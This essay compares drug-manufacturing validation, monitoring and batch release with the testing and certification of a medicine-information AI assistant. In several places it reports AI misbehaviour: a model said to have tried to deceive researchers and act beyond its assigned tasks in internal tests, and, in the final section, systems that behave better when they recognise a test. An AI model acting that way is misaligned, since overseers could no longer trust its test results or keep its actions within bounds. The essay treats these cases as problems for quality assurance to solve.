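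*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested whole answers from five open models to 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its top-scoring token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. The researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples by adjusting a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely. Rewording one question raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700, so a low rate on one wording is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

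Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead changed the model's weights to estimate the probabilities of rare events, and checked their estimates against known probabilities as low as one in a billion. For their simplest events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. But on the smaller of their two models, about one estimate in twenty for such rare events was wrong by a factor of 16 or more.

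An altered model can also miss some of the ways the original fails, which makes the estimate too low or unstable. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only the original model. The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies those that seem to be heading towards a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the total probability the same. Poor choices of which answers to copy or drop make the estimate noisier, but it remains correct on average.

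These methods measure rare failures rather than extrapolate to them, but only failures that a grader can recognise. They also typically need access to the model's internals, so a health service that rents a hosted model would have to ask the supplier to do the work. Most of them measure the failure rate on one question at a time, so estimating a failure rate for the assistant also requires a representative set of questions.

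### A million answers a month

If the assistant gives a million answers a month, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 dangerous answers a month. Reducing this to one a month requires a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and showing that directly takes about three million test runs without a failure.

The computing is affordable, but at a minute per answer, marking would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 years of one pharmacist's working time. A program could do most of the marking by comparing each dose with the leaflet, but the result would then depend heavily on which errors the program could detect. If it could not read doses written in words, and the assistant got such a dose wrong in one answer in 100,000, the assistant could pass with a failure rate ten times the limit. The service would also need three million different questions, which is three months' worth at the new volume, and would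 have to keep the system unchanged throughout.

| Claim about the assistant | Standing | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers state an excessive dose | Testable | About 3,000 clean runs on real questions |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 do | Testable in principle | Three million different questions and a checker with almost no blind spots |
| On one given question, the chance of an excessive dose is below 1 in 10 million | Measurable, so far only in small models | Access to the model, and a method that finds all the likely ways of failing |
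| The worst of the next 100,000 questions produces an excessive dose in under 10% of runs | Extrapolation | Future questions that resemble the tested ones, and a tail that keeps its shape |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 answers are dangerous in any way | No support | A complete list of dangers, which nobody has |

The health service could also change the system so that less depends on the model. Drug regulators expect makers to sterilise a medicine in its final container if it can withstand this, and to use aseptic filling only if it cannot. Similarly, a short program could copy the dose from the leaflet and block any answer in which the model writes its own dose. Pharmacists and engineers could check the program line by line and run it on every leaflet, which would give them the kind of prior evidence that a language model lacks. They would still need to test how often the assistant picks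 the wrong leaflet, and test runs would remain the only evidence for the rest of each answer.

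## Continued process verification and change control

The assistant's trial lasted two weeks, and its result applies to the system as it was then. Any later change in the system, or in what people ask it, could raise the failure rate without an obvious fault. Drug makers have the same worry about worn equipment and new deliveries of powder, and they address it in the third stage of validation, continued process verification.

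In this stage the FDA expects a company to track data on incoming materials, the process and the finished product, preferably under a plan drawn up by someone trained in statistics. The company also reviews complaints, deviations and reports of side effects, and encourages the people who run the line to report what they notice.

### Two kinds of variation

The statistics used in continued process verification go back to Walter Shewhart, who published a book on quality control in 1931. He separated two kinds of variation. Common causes are the many small influences that are always present, such as slight differences in how powder settles, and they make a process vary within a predictable range. A special cause, such as a worn part, stands out from these. A process with only common causes is stable, or "in control". The remedy for a special cause is to find and remove it, whereas reducing common-cause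 variation means redesigning the process.

Confusing the two can make a process worse. Suppose tablet strength varies randomly around 500 mg, and after every batch an operator adjusts the machine to offset that batch's full deviation from 500 mg. Each batch then carries its own random error minus the previous one's, which doubles the variance. The FDA wants procedures that guard against both overreacting to single events and missing real changes. A developer who adds a line to the assistant's instructions after every wrong answer is probably overreacting. The wrong answer may be within the usual error rate, and the new line may change other answers.

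### A control chart for the assistant

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits three standard deviations above and below its usual average. For the share of n answers that a grader flags, with a usual share of p̄, the limits are

p̄ ± 3 √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n).

Suppose the health service grades 2,000 randomly chosen answers a day and the grader normally flags 0.6% of them, or 12. The standard deviation is 0.17 percentage points, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the normal rate, is about 1.1%. A day with 23 or more flags exceeds it, which happens by chance about once a year. There is also a lower limit, because a day with almost no flags may mean the grader has stopped working.

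Suppose the true rate of excessive doses rises from 0.1% to 0.45%. With the grader's 90% catch rate and 0.5% false-alarm rate, flags rise to about 0.9%, or 18 a day. The chance of reaching the alarm threshold of 23 on any one day is about 15%, so an alarm takes roughly a week on average. By then the assistant has given about 300 excessive doses, compared with the usual 70.

The chart reacts slowly because most flagged answers are not errors. If pharmacists read the flagged answers each day, the service can chart just the confirmed errors, which normally average 1.8 a day. An alarm set at seven confirmed errors in a day gives about as many false alarms as the first chart but reacts much sooner.

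| True failure rate | Average wait, charting all flags | Average wait, charting confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (normal) | About a year (false alarm) | About a year (false alarm) |
| 0.2% | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 0.45% | 1 week | 1 to 2 days |
| 1% | 1 day | 1 day |

The formula assumes that the underlying rate is the same every day, but people may ask harder questions at weekends or in the flu season. The service should therefore compare the limits with several weeks of real data and widen them if the rate varies more from day to day than the formula predicts.

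A stable process stays within its control limits, which describe how it behaves, but it may still fail to meet the acceptance limits, which describe what users can tolerate. For the tablets in the earlier Cpk example, the control limits are 485 and 515 mg, inside acceptance limits of 475 and 525 mg. A batch at 518 mg is acceptable but needs an investigation because it is outside the control limits. Process capability is the margin between the two sets of limits, and a company should calculate it only while the process is stable. For a pass-or-fail attribute like the assistant's, the nearest equivalent is the failure rate over a stable period. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the assistant has no margin below its limit of 1 in 1,000, even if its chart shows a stable process.

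Charts also cannot track very rare failures. If one answer in a million is dangerous, a daily sample of 2,000 will contain a dangerous answer about once every 500 days. A tenfold rise in the rate would move the share of flagged answers from 0.5001% to 0.5009%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The health service has to treat each dangerous answer as an event to investigate, as the FDA treats a contaminated vial in a media fill. It can also chart more frequent events that might lead to a dangerous answer, such as the search tool fetching a leaflet for the wrong strength.

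### Faults that nobody planned

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, although the company had not intended to change the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among servers increased that share. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users whose requests went to the wrong server were likely to have later requests sent there too.

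The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips, and sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

Suppose the assistant had such a fault and 10% of misrouted answers stated an excessive dose. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.18%, and the chart of all flags would take nearly four months on average to raise an alarm. If 16% were misrouted, the rate would rise to 1.7%, and the chart would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day.

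Anthropic learned of the trouble mainly from users. Its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*), partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, objected that the faulty code apparently had no proper unit tests, which check one component at a time, and that Anthropic's remedy was to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is consistent with pharmaceutical practice, in which a company checks the equipment as well as the tablets.

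The health service could make its monitoring more sensitive by asking the assistant the same 200 questions every day. It should choose questions the assistant sometimes gets wrong, because the assistant may still answer those it always gets right correctly during a moderate fault. If the assistant normally answers 80% of the questions correctly, the lower control limit is about 71.5%, and a fall to 70% would usually trigger an alarm within two days. Because the questions never change, a drop points to a change in the system rather than in what people are asking.

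### The same model from different suppliers

Several companies may host the same open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compared these companies' services with its own installation of the official weights. On a test of how well models use software tools, some services running gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference installation. For GLM-5.2, the services with the tightest limits on output length scored no more than half as high as the reference on hard scientific questions, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. Most services running DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

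Suppliers can also alter a model's accuracy by storing its weights with fewer digits or by misreading its tool calls. A health service that moves its assistant to a cheaper host has therefore changed its process, even if the model's name and weights are the same.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three tests: 500 tool-use tasks run three times each, 250 reasoning questions run ten times, and 25 questions about long documents run 25 times. Confidence intervals are calculated from the variation between repeats. This is a sound way to compare two hosts on the same questions, but 25 questions are weak evidence about long documents in general, however often they are repeated. The tests are also deliberately weighted towards hard questions, so differences between hosts may be smaller in everyday use. Each result is dated because a host can change its set-up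 at any time.

A user can also check whether a host is serving the expected model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin take one sample of text from the host and one from a trusted copy, and test statistically whether both could have come from the same distribution. A drug maker similarly tests the identity of incoming ingredients. For a closed model there is no trusted copy, but the health service could save a large sample of outputs during its trial and compare later ones with it. A difference would show only that something had changed, so the service would still have to find out whether the doses were affected.

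### Monitoring under draft Annex 22

The European draft requires both kinds of monitoring. Under PIC/S's text, the manufacturer regularly checks a model's performance, for instance to detect deteriorating lighting above an inspection camera. It also defines measures of input drift and checks that the inputs remain within the range for which it tested the model. A separate clause calls for effective ways to detect unauthorised changes to the model.

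Monitoring the assistant's inputs takes little work, because a program can count the languages and medicines in questions without judging any answers. If 2% of 10,000 daily questions normally concern one medicine, the usual number is 200 and the upper limit is about 242. If a news story raised the number to 2,000, the increase would be obvious within hours, and pharmacists could check the answers about that medicine the same day. But the program would miss anything it wasn't set up to count, such as a new slang name for a drug.

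The clause on unauthorised changes is harder to satisfy with a hosted model, which the supplier may change without notice. The health service would need a contract that fixes the model version and guarantees notice of any change, and would use the daily questions to check whether the supplier keeps to it.

### Finding the cause

When a drug maker finds a problem, it carries out corrective and preventive action (CAPA). Corrective action removes the cause of a problem that has occurred, and preventive action removes the cause of one that might occur, so both depend on finding the cause.

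In Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, Kayla Britt describes an AI agent that checks a production record against an approved document for the wrong product strength, finds nothing wrong, and never sends the record to the quality staff. Saying that the agent missed the error doesn't explain the failure. Britt distinguishes failures with a locatable cause, like this one, from intrinsic variation, which remains after an investigator has ruled out locatable defects. CAPA usually assumes one dominant cause, so it does not suit intrinsic failures, which no single correction can remove. Britt also warns that faults in the data a system inherits can look like chance variation.

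An engineer could tell the two apart for the assistant by replaying a failed question 100 times with the original leaflet and settings. If the dose is wrong 95 times, something about that question or its materials is responsible. If the engineer then substitutes the right leaflet and gets 100 correct answers, the search tool is probably the cause. If the dose is wrong only once in 100 runs and the engineer finds no fault in any component, the failure is probably intrinsic, and the service can reduce such failures only by improving the system or adding a check. If the dose is never wrong, the original error may have been a rare output or the result of a server fault that has since cleared.

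This method finds the component responsible for a failure, but often not the reason. An engineer may learn that deleting one sentence from the instructions restores the right dose, but not why the model reacted to that sentence, and so cannot predict which other sentences would cause the same error. When a company traces a fault to wear in a tablet press, it also learns which other machines to inspect. Investigators can also use the label "intrinsic" as an excuse to stop early, so the service should compare the rate of failures given that label with the usual rate for each type of question.

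Even ordinary software faults can be hard to locate in these systems. Anthropic's compiler fault came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The company reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault there. Its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it did not identify Opus 3 as another affected model until 12 September. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. A health service would have the same difficulty, so it should decide before launch who may read a failed conversation and how long to keep the logs.

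### Which changes need a new test

Before changing a process, a drug maker must document the change and the reasons for it, and get approval from its quality unit. The FDA adds that the change may call for further design work and another qualification. Draft Annex 22 has a similar rule for changes to the model, the system around it, the process or the physical objects the model examines. The manufacturer must assess every change and fully justify any decision not to retest.

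Under ICH guideline Q12, completed in 2019, a company must also tell the regulator when it changes an established condition, which is a legally binding detail of a product or its manufacture that is necessary to assure quality. If the risk is high, it needs approval first. The company manages other changes under its own quality system. A company that understands its process well can justify fewer established conditions. By that reasoning the assistant should have many, since nobody can say in advance which words in its instructions matter.

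Q12 also lets a company agree a change with the regulator in advance. The company submits a protocol describing the change, the tests and the acceptance criteria, and after approval it can usually make the change with less regulatory review. The FDA has a similar arrangement for AI medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan, and issued final guidance on it in December 2024. The plan lists the intended modifications, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can introduce those modifications without a new application. The device must keep its intended use, and the maker cannot use the plan to introduce a modification that fails its tests.

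Neither arrangement covers the assistant as such, but they suggest how a certifier could treat four common changes.

| Change | What it could affect | Could a plan agreed in advance cover it? | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the instructions | Any answer | Yes, for a stated purpose and with fixed tests | All attributes, on stored and new questions |
| New tool, such as a drug-interaction checker | Answers that use it, and how the model uses its other tools | Only if the plan names the tool | The tool alone, then the whole system |
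| Fine-tune on new pharmacist-written answers | Any answer | Yes, if the training recipe stays the same | A full trial |
| New base model | Everything, including the kinds of error the filter and grader must catch | In principle, but the plan would amount to a full qualification | A full trial, with the filter and grader revalidated |

An edit to the instructions can have serious effects, even though it looks like the smallest of these changes. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told its programming assistant Claude Code to limit final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and text between tool uses to 25 words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company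 withdrew the edit after four days. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to these instructions and introduces riskier changes gradually.

### What regulators are considering

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. As Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper is a set of 26 questions, not guidance, on topics including risk, monitoring after launch, and agents. The law firm Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model (the general-purpose model the device maker builds on) as well as the maker's own version.

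The paper also proposes that suppliers of foundation models could give the FDA confidential information in a master file. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with an existing arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule can tell the agency how it makes the capsule without telling the drug company. Filing would not authorise the model for any use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety itself. A master file might therefore help the regulator judge a change of model, but the device maker would not necessarily learn more about what had changed.

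MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so there is no record yet of how a change control plan works for such a device. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in healthcare, which favoured regulating a product throughout its life. Newsroom America's *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) reports that the British regulator is already trying this approach in a supervised testing scheme called the AI Airlock.

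### Can old results count for a new version?

Under ICH guideline Q5E, a company that changes how it makes a biological medicine can often avoid repeating clinical trials if laboratory tests show that the product is highly similar before and after. This works because scientists know a good deal about how the measured properties relate to the medicine's effect on patients. For a language model, equal accuracy on doses before and after a change is weak evidence that the new version still recognises emergencies.

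A new version normally needs 2,995 clean runs to support a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000. If the health service counted 3,000 clean runs of the old version at half value, it would need only 1,495 new ones. But a new version that fails in 1 of 500 runs would have a 5% chance of passing that shorter trial, so the new runs alone support a limit of only 1 in 500. The stricter limit depends on counting old runs at half value, and there is no evidence for that figure.

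Old *marking* is easier to reuse. Suppose pharmacists have marked the old version's answers to 3,000 questions, and the new version states the same dose for the same product in 2,700 of them. A program can confirm those matches, so pharmacists need to read only the other 300 answers, which takes five hours instead of 50. This method doesn't assume that the versions behave alike. However, it applies only to the attribute that the program compares, and the questions become less useful as a test if developers keep editing the system until it passes them. Draft Annex 22 would require the manufacturer to record which test data it used, when, and how many times. The service should add new questions to each trial and rely on those alone if it has tuned the system on the old ones.

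A fine-tuning recipe's track record is also some evidence that future fine-tunes will pass. If ten successive fine-tunes have each passed a full trial, the service can be 95% confident that at least 74% of similar ones would pass. That is useful for planning, but the eleventh fine-tune still needs its own trial.

### Frequent releases

Monitoring transfers to AI better than much of the rest of process validation, because the operator can grade thousands of answers a day and replay the failures. But a control chart only works if the process stays the same long enough to have a usual failure rate, and many AI products change too often for that.

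If the health service released a new version every three days, its chart of all flags would have only a 38% chance of detecting a rise to 0.45% before the next version replaced the faulty one. The chart of confirmed errors would have a much better chance, but a month of its data would combine ten versions. Overlapping changes also make each other's effects harder to identify. Between 4 March and 16 April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that each affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, which the company at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

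A version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing its trial, so if a service tested 26 such versions in a year, there would be a 74% chance that at least one would pass. Having pharmacists read and mark every answer in those trials would take about 1,300 hours.

Combining small changes into fewer releases reduces both problems, though it makes a fault harder to trace to one change. Introducing a new version gradually limits the harm from faults that the tests before release missed. If a version with a failure rate of 0.45% answered 5% of questions for a week, it would give about 16 excessive doses, compared with 315 if it answered all of them. Running the old version alongside the new one also gives a fair comparison, because both receive the same mix of questions. But the smaller share produces fewer failures, so the trial has to be longer. An operator that cannot keep a version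 for even a few weeks must base its claim about that version almost entirely on the tests before release.

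## Batch release and who signs for a model

A validated process can still produce a bad batch. If the power fails while a machine is drying powder for paracetamol tablets, the tablets may crumble even though the process has worked a hundred times before. So besides validating the process for everything it will make, drug makers decide whether each batch, once made, may go on sale. This decision is called batch release.

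The FDA expects validation before any batch goes on sale, so batch release does not replace it. AI developers also speak of "releasing" a model, but it is less clear what counts as a batch or who could sign for it.

### How a drug company releases a batch

US regulations define a batch as a specific quantity, made under one manufacturing order in one production cycle, that the maker intends to be uniform within set limits (*Definitions*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations). For a product made continuously, a "lot" can be the amount made in a given unit of time. The batch or lot number must make it possible to trace the product's complete history.

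The batch record contains much of that history. Under eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), the company first writes a master record, the approved recipe and instructions. One person signs it and a second checks it independently. For every batch, staff copy the master record and add the dates, the machines, the specific deliveries of each ingredient, the test results, who performed and checked each significant step, and the yield. If the ingredients should have made 2 million tablets but made only 1.8 million, the company may have to find out why.

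A quality control unit must review the record before the company distributes the batch. The company chooses who belongs to this unit, which may be a single person. But the regulations give the unit the authority to approve or reject products, and they require rejection of any product that fails its specifications. The company may reprocess rejected products, but they must then meet all the standards.

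The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires a named individual, the Qualified Person (QP), to certify every batch before sale. The QP acts for the manufacturer or importer and needs detailed knowledge of the steps involved. The QP enters each certification in a register that inspectors can consult for at least five years. The certificate states that every manufacturing stage complied fully with GMP and with the product's marketing authorisation. No one can check all of that alone, so the QP may delegate 21 listed tasks, such as making sure the company has audited its suppliers. Until the QP signs, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine.

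Real-time release testing lets a company judge a batch's quality from data collected during production rather than from tests at the end. For example, it may release steam-sterilised injections based on the recorded temperature, pressure and time, instead of waiting 14 days for a sterility test. Under EMA's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025), someone must still independently review the batch and decide whether to release it. If the process data fail, the company cannot in principle switch to testing the finished product. That makes sense for sterility, because the 20-vial test misses so much that a pass would give little reassurance if the records showed that the steriliser ran too cool.

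### What a batch could be for AI

A new version of a model is closer to a new process or a new product than to a batch. It does resemble a batch in that the developer makes it in one go and then decides whether to release it. But a drug company can keep release tests short because it intends its batches to be alike and has already validated the process that makes them. A developer usually intends a new version to behave differently, so the old version's results are weak evidence about the new one, and the changed version needs a fresh trial.

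American rules on medical devices seem to contradict this, because eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) says a batch can consist of devices that share a software version. But the batch is still the set of devices, such as 500 infusion pumps, rather than the version. The regulation has separate requirements for designing and developing the software. Once the maker has approved a version, it can release another copy after checking that the file is identical, which takes a computer seconds.

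A deployed configuration includes the model version, instructions, search tool, filter and hosting. It resembles the master record, the approved recipe that every batch must follow. Two people can sign the configuration, and a program can check every hour that each server still runs what they signed. This check would catch an unauthorised edit to the instructions, but it would not show whether any particular answer was safe.

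A period of service, such as one day, fits the American definition of a lot well, because the day's 10,000 answers are an identified amount that one configuration produced in a unit of time. However, the public has read the answers before anyone can test the lot, so the health service can't use the day's log to decide whether to release them. It can use the log for a recall, by finding bad answers and warning the people who received them.

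Batch release works better for outputs that can wait. Suppose the model writes 1,000 letters overnight telling patients how to take their medicines, and the health service posts them in the morning. A pharmacist can hold the batch, read a sample and reject all the letters if necessary. But if only one letter contains a dangerous dose, the pharmacist must read 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. As with tablets, a small sample is enough only if there is already strong evidence about the process.

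The operator could also treat each output as a batch of one and check it before it takes effect. The assistant would have to hold each answer until the check had finished. Many chatbots display text as the model generates it, so a user might read "eight tablets" before the filter has seen the whole sentence. For an agent, the check has to come after the model chooses an action but before the agent carries it out, such as between drafting an email and sending it. In a live voice conversation, there may be no time for a useful check.

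The service could adapt real-time release testing by using each answer's log to check whether the server ran the approved configuration, whether the search tool fetched the leaflet for the right product, and whether the dose in the answer matches the leaflet. If the trial showed that answers that passed these checks almost never state an excessive dose, the service could release them on the log alone. If 3% of answers failed a check, pharmacists would have to read 300 a day, which takes five hours at a minute each. An answer should still fail if the log shows the wrong leaflet, even if a second model judges the answer acceptable.

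No accountable person approves each answer under this arrangement. American drug rules in the eCFR offer a limited precedent. They allow automated equipment for certain steps that normally require one person to do the work and another to check it, if one person checks that the equipment worked properly. The chief pharmacist could similarly test the program that checks the answers and sign for that program, rather than for 10,000 answers a day.

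### When a test fails

An out-of-specification result is a test result outside its limit. A company that gets one has a motive to test again. FDA inspectors have found firms that repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the failures without scientific justification. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls this "testing into compliance".

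A well-known ruling on retesting is *U.S. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), from the federal district court in New Jersey. Barr, a generic drug maker, used to discard a failing result if retests passed. The government argued that a single failing result should fail the batch unless the company could show that the result was invalid. Barr argued that a batch had failed only when further tests confirmed the failure.

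The court accepted neither position. It called the government's view extreme and left room for scientific judgement, but ruled that retesting cannot go on indefinitely. A company must decide beforehand when testing will stop, and if the results are still unsatisfactory then, it must reject the batch. Three passes out of four tests, or five out of six, could not overcome an unexplained failure, though seven out of eight possibly could.

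Under the FDA's current guidance, the laboratory first looks for its own mistakes, if possible while it still has the solutions it tested. It may invalidate the result only if it can document an event during the test that could reasonably have caused that result. Otherwise the quality unit extends the investigation to production. A written procedure sets the maximum number of retests in advance. If nobody finds a laboratory error, every result counts in the release decision.

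Averaging test results can hide a weak batch. Suppose a drug's strength must be between 90% and 110% of the amount on the label. If a batch first tests at 89% and two retests give 90% and 91%, the average is 90%, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak.

A batch does not always have to be rejected because of an unexplained test failure. In an example from the FDA, the first result is 89.5%, just below the limit, and seven retests all give between 98.8% and 99.1%. A thorough investigation finds nothing wrong in the laboratory or the factory. The quality unit might conclude that the first result did not reflect the batch's true quality.

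That reasoning doesn't carry over to AI runs. The eight measurements come from one sample with one true strength, so seven close results suggest that the outlier was a measurement error. If the assistant states an excessive dose in one run and the right dose in the next seven, the first answer was still wrong, and a user could have received it.

The test of tablet uniformity is a better comparison. The FDA rules out averaging in that test and does not let companies dismiss extreme results as outliers, because the purpose of the test is to find variation. An AI tester should likewise discard a failed run only if the test itself was faulty, for example because the wrong version was on the server. A version can still pass with one genuine failure if the protocol allowed for it.

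### Running an evaluation until it passes

Suppose a version has a 20% chance of passing a safety evaluation. If the developer runs the evaluation five times, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%,

and with ten attempts it is 89%. A report on the successful attempt could be accurate in every detail and still mislead anyone who thought it was the only one. Five attempts at the assistant's trial would likewise raise the chance of a pass from 5% to 23% for a version right at the limit.

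Developers can also retest in less obvious ways, such as trying several saved copies from one training run, replacing the grader, or rewording the instructions slightly and calling the result a new version. Some of these changes may be real improvements. A developer should be free to repair a failed system, just as a drug company may reprocess a batch, but the earlier failures should stay on record.

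The report of a successful trial cannot reveal what the developer left out, so whoever signs for the system needs a record of all runs. American drug rules require complete data from every test that a company uses to show compliance. For the assistant, an equivalent record would contain the following for each run:

- a serial number assigned before the run, with the date and time
- the exact configuration, including the temperature and any random seed
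- the question, its source and how the tester selected it
- the leaflet that the search tool fetched, the full answer, and whether the filter blocked it
- every verdict from a grader or pharmacist, including those that somebody later overruled
- the reason for any exclusion or interruption, and who decided on it

The record would also need the calculation behind the final result, any investigations, and a list of all earlier trials, including informal ones, of this version and closely related versions. The person who ran the trial would sign the record, and so would a second person who had checked it.

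Someone could still leave runs out of the record, but comparing it with the server's log, much as drug makers check yield, could expose this. The assistant's protocol calls for 7,100 runs, with 5,300 questions asked once each and 200 of them asked nine more times. If the server's log shows 12,400 answers to the test account, that is 5,300 too many, and somebody has probably run the main trial twice.

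### Who can refuse a release today

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, observers had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, but in internal tests it reportedly failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

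A quality unit has to be able to make this kind of decision, even when it means giving up a product the company wants to sell. Because the decision concerned a version of the model, the closest equivalent in drug manufacturing is a failed qualification rather than a rejected batch. The decision also shows how much depends on the company, which set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results.

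Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A Qualified Person cannot adjust the limits for a medicine in response to a competitor's lower standards, because the marketing authorisation sets them.

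OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To judge whether a later model is safer than an earlier one or only did better in its tests by chance, an outsider would need the complete test records of both.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that, according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September (the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of all kinds). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

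| Who decides or checks | Independence | Duty | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Qualified Person | Acts for the manufacturer, but certifies in their own name | Legal duty for each batch | Nobody may sell the batch without the QP's certificate |
| OpenAI, on GPT-6.1 Astra | The company judged its own model | To meet the company's own standard | Full, and the company used it |
| Safety teams under the accord | Inside the company | Voluntary commitment by the company | Whatever the company grants |
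| Outside auditors under the accord | Outside the company, which hires them | Voluntary commitment by the company, plus the auditor's contract | Whatever the contract or the company grants |

An outside auditor may well be more independent than a Qualified Person (QP), who is often paid by the manufacturer, but has less power to prevent harm if the company can overrule the audit report. A batch stays in quarantine until the QP signs, so managers can pressure the QP but cannot lawfully sell the batch without that signature. EU law also allows member states to suspend a QP during disciplinary proceedings for neglecting their duties.

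Drug makers use outside audits as evidence for the person who certifies each batch, known in Europe as the Qualified Person (QP). The European Commission expects the QP to know the outcome of any audit with a critical impact on quality before certifying the affected batches. The accord's auditors could serve the same purpose if each company gave a named person the duty to consider their findings and the power to hold a model back. This would not require a new profession or an outside body, but unless the law protected that person's power, the company could take it away.

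### Signing for the assistant

A supplier trains the assistant's model, another company may host it, and the health service adds the instructions, search tool and filter. Medicines often pass through several companies too. A QP at each European site can confirm in writing that its stage complied with the rules, and the QP who certifies the finished batch can rely on those confirmations under a formal agreement on who is responsible for what. Similarly, the supplier could confirm which model it delivered and how it tested that model, and the host could confirm the serving set-up.

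The health service shouldn't accept these statements unchecked. American rules let a drug maker rely on a supplier's test report for an ingredient if the maker performs at least one identity test and periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable. The health service could treat the supplier's test scores the same way, confirming that it received the named model and repeating some of the supplier's tests from time to time.

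The chief pharmacist could then certify that the configuration passed its trial, with every run on record, and that the program that releases individual answers passed its own test. The servers should run only configurations with this certificate, much as a drug company may use validated computer systems to keep uncertified batches out of saleable stock. The assistant will keep giving thousands of new answers every day after the pharmacist signs, whereas a batch of tablets is complete when the QP signs. The certificate therefore needs an expiry date, and the pharmacist must be able to withdraw it at any time.

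The developer of a general-purpose model can name a person with the power to refuse a release, and require a full test record before that person decides. That person could certify particular claims about the model, such as a tested failure rate for a stated use. But a pharmaceutical Qualified Person certifies full compliance with a written authorisation that defines the product and the limits it must meet. Nobody has written such limits for most uses of a general-purpose model, so a signature on the whole model would show who was responsible but not what they had checked.

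## Representative testing when the system can recognise a test

A pharmacist who signs for the medicine-information assistant relies on an assumption behind every calculation so far, that the answers nobody tested resemble the ones somebody did. For the assistant, the argument from the trial to the signed claim has five premises:

1. The trial questions are a random sample of the questions people ask.
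2. The system in the trial is the one the public uses.
3. On any given question, the system is as likely to fail in the trial as in use.
4. The markers notice failures.
5. The trial had enough runs, and few enough failures, to rule out a rate above the limit.

In the assistant's protocol, random selection covers the first premise, a frozen configuration the second, planted errors the fourth and arithmetic the fifth, but nothing covers the third. Drug makers can assume the third premise holds for tablets, because a tablet cannot detect that it has been selected for testing. If a system behaves better when it detects a test, the third premise is false, even if the other four hold.

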